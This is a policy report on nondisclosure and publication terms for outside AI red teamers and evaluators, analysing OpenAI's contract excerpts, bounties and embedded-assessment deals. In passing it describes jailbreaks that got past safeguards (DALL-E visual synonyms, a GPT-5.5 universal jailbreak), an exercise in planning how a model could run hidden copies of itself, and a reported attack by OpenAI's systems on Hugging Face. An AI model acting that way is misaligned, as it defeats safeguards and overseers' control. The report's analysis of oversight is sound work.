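# Nondisclosure agreements for AI red teamers and their effect on public scrutiny

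## Who tests AI models from outside, and why are they asked to keep quiet?

AI companies often let outsiders test a new model before its release. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and for ways around the model's safeguards. Nearly all first sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing information it defines as confidential. At launch the company usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For most readers, the system card is the only account they see of what the testers found.

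Much of this work is called red teaming, which OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines as using people or AI to explore a new system's risks in a structured way. OpenAI brought in outside experts in early 2022 for its image generator DALL-E 2, then for GPT-4 and the models after it. The groups grew to more than 100 external red teamers for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which says they spoke 45 languages between them and worked on unfinished versions for several months before launch.

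### The testers

An external red teamer is someone outside the company who attacks or probes a model to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Many know far more about some other field than about AI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes choosing scientists and cybersecurity specialists to test GPT-4, and people who knew about misleading images and bias to test DALL-E 3. OpenAI also asks some experts to judge a model without attacking its safeguards. Before launching GPT-5, it gave a panel a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request however harmful, and had them score how much its biology advice would help a novice.

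Third-party evaluators are organisations that use their own methods to test a model or review a company's risk evidence. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities. Sometimes an evaluator checks the company's work without running tests. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it had outsiders review its experiments on worst-case misuse because few of them had the computing infrastructure to repeat the experiments.

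Companies can also hire vendors to red team their models. A vendor's crowdworkers write hostile prompts and rate the answers. Their contract is normally with the vendor, so the AI company's confidentiality terms apply to them through that contract. In bug-bounty programs, the company pays people who report a weakness, and pays more for a serious one. Most participants attack a product already on sale, so the main secret they hold is the weakness they found.

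Government bodies also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release, by agreement with the companies. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which supports this government work, including Kenya and the European Union.

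The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works for an outside evaluation organization but is placed inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026. The red teamer was told to imagine being an evil version of the company's model Claude and to plan how to run copies of itself there unnoticed.

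Outside testers differ widely in how much they know. A bounty hunter may have seen only what a paying customer could see, while an embedded evaluator may have read internal documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats a confidentiality agreement as part of the "security readiness" that an assessor must show before getting privileged access.

### What the contracts restrict

An NDA defines what information is confidential, and the signer agrees not to disclose it or use it for anything except the agreed work. The exceptions typically cover information that is already public, that the signer already knew, or that the signer properly learned from somebody else. The contract may also set how long the duty lasts, often with a longer term for trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as it is kept secret. The contract excerpts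 in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) broadly follow this pattern, and they also make the agreement's own terms confidential. A signer who breaks the agreement risks being sued and, probably sooner, not being invited back.

Three other terms are easy to confuse with an NDA. Suppose a tester discovers a month before launch that a model refuses to write phishing emails in English but writes them when asked in Welsh. Under a plain NDA, the tester must keep this inside the company until an exception applies, such as when a newspaper independently publishes the same finding. After that, the tester may discuss the published facts and call the launch reckless.

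A non-disparagement clause would forbid that remark, because it is a promise not to criticise the other party, even with information that is already public. Publication approval means the company must approve a tester's paper before it appears, so it can block the whole paper, including the harmless parts. A redaction right only lets the company remove specified information from a text that will still be published. The company could delete the Welsh trick, but readers would still learn that a safeguard had failed.

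Companies have used both publication approval and redaction rights. OpenAI reviews and approves publications from third-party assessments, and says it does so to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR negotiated looser terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The four companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

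### The reasons for secrecy

Some of what testers know would do real damage in public, though for reasons that differ in strength and in how long they last.

If a company hasn't announced a model, competitors who learn that an evaluator is testing it can infer that a release may be near. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to a model can reveal something by exclusion, and it lists bets on public prediction markets as another possible leak. Early access also raises a fairness concern because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, red teamers with their own research or business interests get a head start on everyone else. Most of these reasons for secrecy weaken once the model is released.

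Trade secrets are a longer-lasting reason for confidentiality. OpenAI published the architecture of GPT-3, its 2020 model, but withheld that of GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape". Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, illustrate the value of such secrets with an estimate that better designs halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Testers can learn such secrets without being given any documents. Evaluators want the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, because these make their measurements more precise for the same cost, but an attacker can use them to work out parts of the model's hidden structure. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could plausibly deal with this risk.

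The best argument for NDAs from the public's point of view is that a company that trusts the contract can show testers more, which helps them find more problems. OpenAI makes this case for its agreements, and for GPT-5 it did give several organisations the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. But companies can also keep commercial secrets for less respectable reasons. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its training data as a defence against copyright claims.

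Some technical information is dangerous no matter who has it. To test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, an evaluator may need a set of questions with correct answers. That set amounts to a partial manual, and it remains dangerous after the model goes on sale. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold such datasets from the public but publish how they made and validated them, perhaps with a few synthetic examples.

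The reason for secrecy that security researchers know best is to keep weaknesses from being exploited before they are fixed. External red teamers found that they could get DALL-E to produce sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of one thing that looks like another, which got past the existing defences. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. Had the testers published first, anyone with access could have used the trick. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, also report privately so that the client has time to fix the problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw on that precedent in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and add that the findings should eventually become public so that the whole industry can learn from them.

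A company can also disclose a weakness without revealing how to exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden answers about hacking on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports the finding and describes how the testers built software to reuse the pattern from one turn of a conversation to the next, but it leaves out the pattern itself.

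### What evaluators want to hide

Testers also keep secrets, especially their test questions. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well from memory and the test stops measuring anything useful. OpenAI's o3 model was therefore tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. The benchmark's creators withheld the fully private set because running a test on a company's servers exposes the questions to the company.

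Testing methods can also need protection. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and changed how the emission controls worked outside the test. An AI developer would not need such software to game a test, since it normally knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

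Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide. An NDA helps protect the owner's secrets, because the evaluator can see them on condition of not sharing them. The evaluator's secrets, such as test questions, are harder to protect. A developer can promise not to store the questions, and OpenAI offers this "where needed", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that the promise was kept.

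METR has published the most detailed public account of secrecy on the testers' side, describing its confidentiality policy as of 17 February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. The most restricted information includes the abilities of unreleased models, the timing of evaluations and the name of the developer. Only the researchers on an evaluation may see the model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New staff practise deflecting curious acquaintances in mock questioning, and METR logs slips and near-misses.

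Most of these rules protect the companies' secrets. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work, although the levels also cover its funding, its policy work and its relationships with AI companies. Staff who comment on an AI company must rely only on public information and avoid sweeping judgements. For example, they may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should not say that no company has a system that comes close to doing a certain task. Staff can still criticise companies under this rule, which a non-disparagement clause would prevent, but outsiders hear only what was already public, even if the researcher knows more.

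### What the company learns and what the public learns

Under these arrangements, information goes mostly to the company, which can receive everything, including the prompts that worked, the severity ratings, the tester's opinion of the safeguards and any complaint about the time allowed. The public gets only what the company puts into the system card and whatever the tester may publish separately.

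Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and leave out how the tests worked, and that some do not name the evaluators. The testing contracts are almost always confidential and negotiated case by case, so regulators and the public usually cannot see who had the right to publish what. Brundage and colleagues base some of this on their own experience. Several of them work for METR or Apollo Research, so they are in a position to know, but their employers would gain from stronger auditing. They accept that there are legitimate reasons to withhold some information, but judge that these fall far short of explaining the gaps.

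Each reason for confidentiality protects something specific, whether a launch date, an architecture, a recipe, a working attack or a list of questions. To judge whether a company released a model too early, the public would want to know other things, such as whether the testers found something serious, whether the company fixed it and how long the testers had to look. Those facts can usually be disclosed without revealing what needs protecting, as with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. Some cases will be hard, since even a short statement that a model fails in a specific area may draw attackers to it.

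Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expects evaluators to decide who sees which findings, and advises them to give full detail to the developer, sensitive material to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and a safer version to everyone else. But if a contract requires the developer's approval to publish, the company that wants to sell the model decides what goes in the public version. Outsiders may not know there was a decision to make. Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors, and Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders typically can't tell in such cases whether the assessors are allowed to discuss their work.

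## What does OpenAI's agreement say, and what may a tester say after launch?

In 2023 OpenAI advertised for outside experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid specialists it could call on to test its models. The commitment could be as small as five hours a year. Members would stay free to publish their own research, but OpenAI warned applicants that red teaming projects often come with NDAs or stay confidential "for an indefinite period". OpenAI went further in its FAQ, where it said all work for the network would fall under an NDA. That included work on models already on sale, which OpenAI might also ask members to test.

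An indefinite period has no fixed end, but it doesn't necessarily last forever. The call was an advertisement rather than a contract, and it did not include the NDA. Applicants could therefore see that they might have to keep quiet for a long time, but not what they would have to keep quiet about or what would release them. OpenAI noted that it had published many red teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, so a finding could become public even if the person who made it had to stay silent.

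On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with third parties that assess models before launch. It called the excerpts "illustrative", and they leave out much of the contracts. OpenAI treats these assessments as separate from its red teaming, so a member of the Red Teaming Network may have signed quite different terms.

### The three excerpts

The excerpt headed "Research Publications" governs what testers may publish. It applies to their "work product", which the excerpts don't define but which presumably includes their prompts, results and reports. Testers either keep the right to use this material or receive a licence from OpenAI to use it, so OpenAI apparently owns the material under at least some agreements.

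Under this publication clause, testers may use their work for research, academic publishing, science or education on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, and it can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent. Testers must also send the text to OpenAI and get written approval before they publish or disclose anything. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause sets no deadline and doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds, so as worded it would let OpenAI refuse a paper that contained no confidential information.

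The publication clause also makes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with their outputs and any work product that comes from using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester proposes to publish, regardless of when the test took place. If a tester finds a flaw in January and the same model launches in March, this definition no longer covers the flaw in April. But "models" includes "versions and snapshots thereof", so an early version that OpenAI never releases remains non-public even after a later one is released.

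The excerpt headed "Confidential Information" is much broader. It requires testers to protect anything they learn through the work about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research, as well as their own work product and the terms of the agreement. They may use this material only to do the job for OpenAI. The usual exceptions apply. The clause has no end date, and nothing in it changes at launch.

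Taken literally, these two clauses conflict. If all work product is confidential, and testers may publish it only when it discloses nothing confidential, then testers can't publish any of it until OpenAI lifts the ban case by case.

The remaining excerpt has no heading. It lists exemptions from a duty of confidentiality set out in an earlier passage, which OpenAI did not publish. This exemptions clause releases testers in several ways:

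- The duty ends two years after the disclosure of a piece of information, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as the secret does.
- A non-commercial research or academic publication may include anything OpenAI has approved in writing. It may also include results from the version that OpenAI made generally available to the public, but not results from any other version.
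- The usual exceptions apply here too, and the duty also does not cover anything that colleagues develop independently without ever having had access to OpenAI's information.
- Testers may disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

### At least two different contracts

The tester is a "Supplier" in the publication and confidentiality clauses but a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in the exemptions clause, where the term for OpenAI's models also changes to "OpenAI Technology". The excerpts seem to come from at least two templates, and a tester's rights depend on which one they signed.

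The biggest difference is that a supplier needs OpenAI's written approval to publish work product even after the model's public launch, while a researcher under the exemptions clause needs approval only for results that don't come from the released version. The two-year limit also appears only in the exemptions clause, though the supplier contract may have a time limit in the parts OpenAI left out of the excerpts.

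OpenAI has described its practice in terms closer to the exemptions clause. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, in a survey response that evaluators may publish without approval after release if they test the deployed model "independently". Red-teaming findings stay under the NDA, and evaluators need OpenAI's permission to publish them. OpenAI also has the final say on which parts of an evaluator's report go into a system card. In November the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded the same position for GPT-5.

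### Which version the tester saw

So it matters a lot whether the tester used the version that went on sale. Testers often used other versions, either instead or as well. OpenAI told the OECD that GPT-4o's red teamers worked with snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. For o3 and GPT-5, assessors received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) as well as the final launch candidates.

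Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early version that has no safeguards shows the company the basic risks while it still has time to act on them. They also warn that such a version does not represent the safety of the product customers will get. A company can therefore fairly object to a headline about a flaw it fixed before launch.

The more revealing a tester's access is, the less likely it is that launch will free the tester to disclose the results. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested both as the final checkpoint and in a "railfree" version. If OpenAI released that final checkpoint, results from it stop being "non-public" at launch. Results from a helpful-only model would stay non-public indefinitely under the publication clause, because such a model is not meant for the public. Yet those results may be the best evidence of what a model knows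 about, say, growing a virus, because the model doesn't refuse to answer.

### One tester on three dates

Suppose OpenAI gives a tester a checkpoint on Monday 12 January 2026 and wants the findings by the end of Thursday. The tester finds that the checkpoint writes phishing emails when asked in Welsh, and reports this. OpenAI launches a later version of the model on 10 March. The tester would like to make four statements in public:

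1. "The released model writes phishing emails in Welsh", with an example.
2. "The January checkpoint did too", with an example.
3. "We had four days."
4. "My contract forbids me to say how long we had."

In February the tester can say almost nothing. The first statement requires a released model, and there isn't one yet. The publication clause makes the checkpoint and its outputs confidential, and the confidentiality clause covers the remaining statements. The exemptions clause would let the tester speak only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI is unlikely to give for a model it hasn't announced.

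The table shows how each clause, taken by itself, applies after launch. In the last column, "not exempt" is correct only if the unpublished part of the contract makes the information confidential.

| Statement | Date | Publication clause | Confidentiality clause | Exemptions clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model's output | April 2026 | Not confidential, but needs approval if it is work product | Confidential if it is work product | Allowed in non-commercial research |
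| | January 2028 | Same | Same | Same |
| Checkpoint's output | April 2026 | Confidential | Confidential | Not exempt |
| | January 2028 | Confidential | Confidential | Allowed unless a trade secret |
| "We had four days" | April 2026 | Not listed as confidential, but needs approval if part of a paper on the work | Confidential on a plain reading | Not exempt |
| | January 2028 | Same | Same | Allowed unless a trade secret |
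| "My contract forbids me to say so" | April 2026 | Not listed as confidential | Confidential | Not exempt |
| | January 2028 | Not listed as confidential | Confidential | Allowed |

For the released model, the tester's best course in April is to open an ordinary paid account and repeat the test. The new output comes from a public product and was not made for OpenAI, so it is probably not work product. But the confidentiality clause forbids testers to use what they learned as well as to reveal it, and the tester only thought of trying Welsh because it worked in January. OpenAI's survey answer suggests it would not object to a test run "independently", but someone who already knows what to try may not count as independent.

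An evaluation organisation can avoid this problem under the exemptions clause by having a staff member who never saw the checkpoint test the public model from scratch. Whatever that person finds is independently developed. METR already restricts a model's outputs to the staff working on that evaluation, so it would have other staff who could do this, but a freelance red teamer wouldn't.

The checkpoint's output is still confidential in April under every clause. If the launched model has the same flaw, the tester can show that it writes phishing emails in Welsh, as any customer could, but a customer would have no way to show that OpenAI knew. To say "I reported this in January and they launched anyway", the tester has to reveal a result from the checkpoint and a private exchange with the company, both of which are still confidential after launch.

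If the tester's contract has the two-year limit, the tester may discuss the January 2026 outputs and the four-day deadline by 20 January 2028. The limit runs separately for each piece of information, starting when it is disclosed, so anything OpenAI told the tester at launch in March 2026 stays covered until March 2028. Under the supplier wording, which shows no time limit, the tester is in the same position as in April 2026.

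The fourth statement, that a tester's contract bans talk of the testing period, reveals one of the "terms and conditions" that the confidentiality clause protects. This is so even though OpenAI has announced that its assessors sign NDAs, and METR has said publicly that it worked under a "standard NDA" and that OpenAI had to approve its post. If testers can't make the fourth statement, the public can't distinguish a tester with nothing to report from one who isn't allowed to report. Testers have had a partial workaround since November 2025, because the excerpts in OpenAI's post are now public knowledge. A tester can point to the post and let people draw their own conclusions, although confirming that their own contract contains the same words is riskier.

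### How a court might read the wording

A judge might interpret the agreement more favorably to the tester than the table suggests. Courts usually try to give every clause some effect, so a judge would probably treat the publication clause as an exception to the broad ban on disclosing work product, because otherwise the clause would permit nothing. That would remove the contradiction, but the tester would still need OpenAI's approval.

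Contract law may also limit OpenAI's power to refuse approval. In many US states, a party with discretion under a contract has to use it in good faith. A tester could argue that OpenAI broke this duty if it blocked a paper only because the paper was embarrassing. But the tester would have to prove that motive, while OpenAI would only need to point to something in the paper that it could plausibly call confidential. The excerpts also don't show which state's or country's law applies.

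Whether a tester may say "We had four days" is harder to predict. The confidentiality clause covers information about OpenAI's "research or development" that the tester gets through the work, and a testing schedule easily fits that description. But the tester could argue that four days in January is a fact about their own working life. OpenAI would also struggle to show that the disclosure caused a loss once the model was on sale. Many courts interpret unclear wording in favour of the side that didn't draft it, which would help the tester. These arguments are of limited use, though, because a tester has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

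The agreement leaves unclear when the two-year limit starts for test results. The two years run from "disclosure", but OpenAI did not exactly disclose the Welsh phishing email to the tester, who prompted the checkpoint to write it. A court would probably count from the day the tester saw the email, since otherwise the limit would never apply to test results.

The exception for trade secrets is likely to cause disputes. In US law, a trade secret must have economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The fact that testers had a four-day window in 2026 would hardly qualify in 2028. A phishing email wouldn't either, but a long record of a checkpoint's reasoning might if it revealed how OpenAI trained the model. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person who knew of past dealings with AI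 companies said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Courts in some US states have refused to enforce confidentiality duties with no time limit when the information isn't a trade secret, while others enforce them as written. A red teamer who joined OpenAI's network on the understanding that projects might stay confidential indefinitely could only find out whether that duty was enforceable by asking a lawyer or by disclosing the information and taking the risk.

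Courts can also consider how the parties have understood a contract. METR wrote that it could freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on already public information. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's account describes looser terms than the publication clause, which requires approval even for a text without secrets. METR may have a less restrictive contract than the excerpts suggest, or OpenAI may be enforcing the same wording less strictly.

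### Facts about the testing stay secret longer

Under the exemptions clause, a tester may disclose a finding about the released model as soon as it launches, but must keep the length of the test confidential for up to two years. The confidentiality clause sets no date after which the tester may disclose the length of the test. The rules for findings and test length differ because OpenAI wrote the exemption to cover results "from the version" that the public can use, and the length of a test isn't a result from any version of a model.

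A finding about the released model is weak evidence of whether the company rushed, because a company can miss a flaw after months of careful testing or release a sound model after careless testing. Most evidence of a rush comes from facts such as how many days the testers had, how far their checkpoint differed from the final version, whether they asked for more time, and what the company did with their warnings. Customers can't learn these facts by using the product.

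OpenAI has kept some details of METR's reviews confidential after a launch. It treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential, so it had METR remove a comparison between a published safety paper on gpt-oss and an earlier draft (METR, 2025). Lucas Sato of METR also listed context about an interim report among the redactions from METR's GPT-5 evaluation. METR said that neither removal changed its conclusions.

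OpenAI can always let testers discuss a fact by publishing it, since information that becomes public through no fault of the tester is no longer confidential. In its July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked only about the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before o3's release, and OpenAI said it was more than two weeks. A tester who got four days would not know from that answer whether they could say so, and the public would not learn the shortest period.

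Two years is also a long delay for evidence about an AI model, since OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than one year. By January 2028 the tester's account could still help a regulator or historian understand how the company behaved in 2026, but it would come too late for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

### OpenAI's newer terms

OpenAI has since agreed to terms that allow some of these facts to be disclosed much earlier. In September 2026 it published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these include time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI also said that month that assessors should have "editorial independence", but two people told Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

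The terms of one resulting agreement are public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, in which staff of the nonprofit research lab work inside OpenAI and review its tests of model behaviour. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the agreement still distinguishes between released and unreleased models.

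Facts about the process get very different treatment. Transluce announced the length of the project before it began, and it will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It may also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected those conclusions. So a Transluce evaluator could tell the public "we had six weeks, and we asked for something we didn't get", which is close to what the tester in the example could not say in April.

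OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations in the pilot. A tester who signed an earlier agreement is still bound by its wording unless OpenAI releases them from it.

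## How do the terms differ between companies and kinds of tester?

OpenAI is unusual in having published any wording from its testing contracts. For most other testers, outsiders have to infer the terms from program rules, press reports and evaluators' accounts of their own conditions. Evaluators who work inside the companies, and so see the most, have won the clearest rights to speak, while someone attacking a product that anybody can buy may have promised to say nothing about it.

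### Bug bounties

In August 2025, a few weeks after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI invited applications for a bounty on the model's biology safeguards. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several jailbreaks. Participants had to accept an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI. OpenAI had set the same terms for a bounty on ChatGPT agent the month before. Neither announcement gave an end date for the confidentiality duty.

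Some secrecy makes sense here, since hardly anyone would want the winning prompt posted on a public forum, but this NDA covers far more than the prompt. Participants couldn't say that they got through all ten questions in an afternoon, or that a jailbreak they reported still worked two months later. These terms are stricter than the exemptions clause in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which lets researchers publish results from the version the public can use. Someone who finds the same jailbreak from an ordinary account, without joining the bounty, has signed no NDA, though OpenAI may close the account for trying.

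OpenAI's bounty program for conventional security flaws, such as a bug that leaks customers' data, has less restrictive terms but doesn't cover jailbreaks. Participants must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises release, which the team aims to do within 90 days of the report. That timing is not guaranteed, but participants at least know roughly when to start asking for authorisation.

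Anthropic has run similar contests to test Claude's safeguards. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safety system in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025, both through the bounty platform HackerOne. Its announcements described the targets and rewards but not the confidentiality terms. HackerOne's general rules for private programs forbid participants from disclosing findings without the company's permission, so participants probably need Anthropic's consent to disclose theirs, regardless of any other agreement they sign.

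Anthropic has been fairly open about the outcomes. In early 2025 it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers, which screen the model's inputs and outputs. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. It then opened a demonstration version to the public and reported that four people had beaten all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That result was unflattering, but the contest was open to everyone, and the winners would have been hard to keep quiet.

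### Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI

A confidentiality agreement can also hide that two organisations are working together. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved.

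Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed in January 2025 that, until around the time o3 launched, the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work or that OpenAI could see much of the dataset. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

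Epoch built a test rather than attacking a model, so this was not a red teamer's NDA. But the contract barred Epoch from disclosing its connection to OpenAI, which is what a reader would most want to know before treating the benchmark as independent. The restriction lifted when o3 launched, which is better than two years later. A careful reader of o3's score could have discovered the connection that same week, but only by checking the acknowledgements of a revised paper.

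### Testers whose terms aren't public

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published the agreements that their outside testers sign. The best evidence on Google DeepMind's and Meta's terms comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which neither Google nor Meta had the right to approve. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what non-public evidence METR could use in the public version. METR opened the public report with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, no company had removed anything important to the conclusions.

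That statement is easy to include and lets readers tell whether a report leaves out anything important. But Google and Meta agreed to these terms for a single exercise, and the red teamers they hire for an ordinary launch may have signed much stricter agreements. xAI did not take part, so there isn't even this indirect evidence about its testers' terms.

Government institutes test models under agreements whose detailed terms are mostly unpublished, and the law also restricts what they can disclose. In the US, federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, whatever the testing agreement says. Freedom-of-information laws in the US and the UK have exemptions for confidential commercial information, so journalists can't easily get the results through a records request. The institutes can still publish when the company and the government are willing.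 In late 2024, the British and American institutes released joint findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Crowdworkers are probably the largest group of testers and the one with the fewest publicly available agreements. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than two dozen data workers for *New York* magazine and The Verge in 2023, found that vendors told them to keep their work secret and gave projects code names, so workers often didn't know who the customer was. A crowdworker who thinks a model needed more testing may therefore not know whose model it was, in which case an NDA hardly matters.

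### The promises of September 2026

The argument over publication rights became public in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon added that they should have editorial independence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise followed revelations that OpenAI's AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

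The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people told Reuters, for its report of 13 October, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that people working inside their offices would take proprietary information to a rival. The negotiators had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

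*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, about a month after they had started promising the opposite. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The story relies on only two unnamed people, but the companies' replies to Reuters support much of it. Anthropic said that the account didn't fit all its work, because evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. That is publication approval, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. An inexperienced evaluator may well misread a result, but the company could send corrections without having the power to block the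 report.

OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. This was milder than its practice in June, when METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers might reasonably check a text for trade secrets, but a communications team protects the company's reputation, so its involvement makes it harder to believe that OpenAI reviewed the post only for confidentiality and accuracy.

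### Anthropic's terms for METR

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, on a Ukrainian news site, Сизов (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

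METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and information about its models' architecture. METR may describe the removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

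*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds in its headline that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic can't suppress a whole report, but the preset categories for redaction still matter a great deal, and its examples of them may not be the full list. In the same announcement, Anthropic named computing power and training as subjects too commercially sensitive to discuss publicly. Evidence about how fast a company is moving is likely to involve both. Anthropic has already used its redaction power on a METR report about AI research at the company. On 4 December, White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the redacted material could "accelerate other AI developers" and declined to supply it.

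Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station resident examiners at the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner can demand documents by law. However, METR can publish, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. METR's terms don't automatically apply to any of them. Judging by its reply to Reuters, Anthropic can still approve or block Accenture's reports if it treats Accenture as a new firm.

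### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The protocols on OpenAI's page cover matters such as employee discussions, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and time to deal with findings before publication. According to NPR, all four organisations will be able to publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. The organisations have released different details about their agreements.

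Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. Its terms let OpenAI request cuts of intellectual property and "other non-public information." The second category is the weak point, since almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. If Transluce objects to a cut, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce doesn't say who decides if they still disagree.

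The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This matters most for internal-only models, because Transluce will have access to at least one but can't publish results about them. If the most worrying behaviour turns up in such a model, a few people responsible for OpenAI's safety will learn of it without the public finding out.

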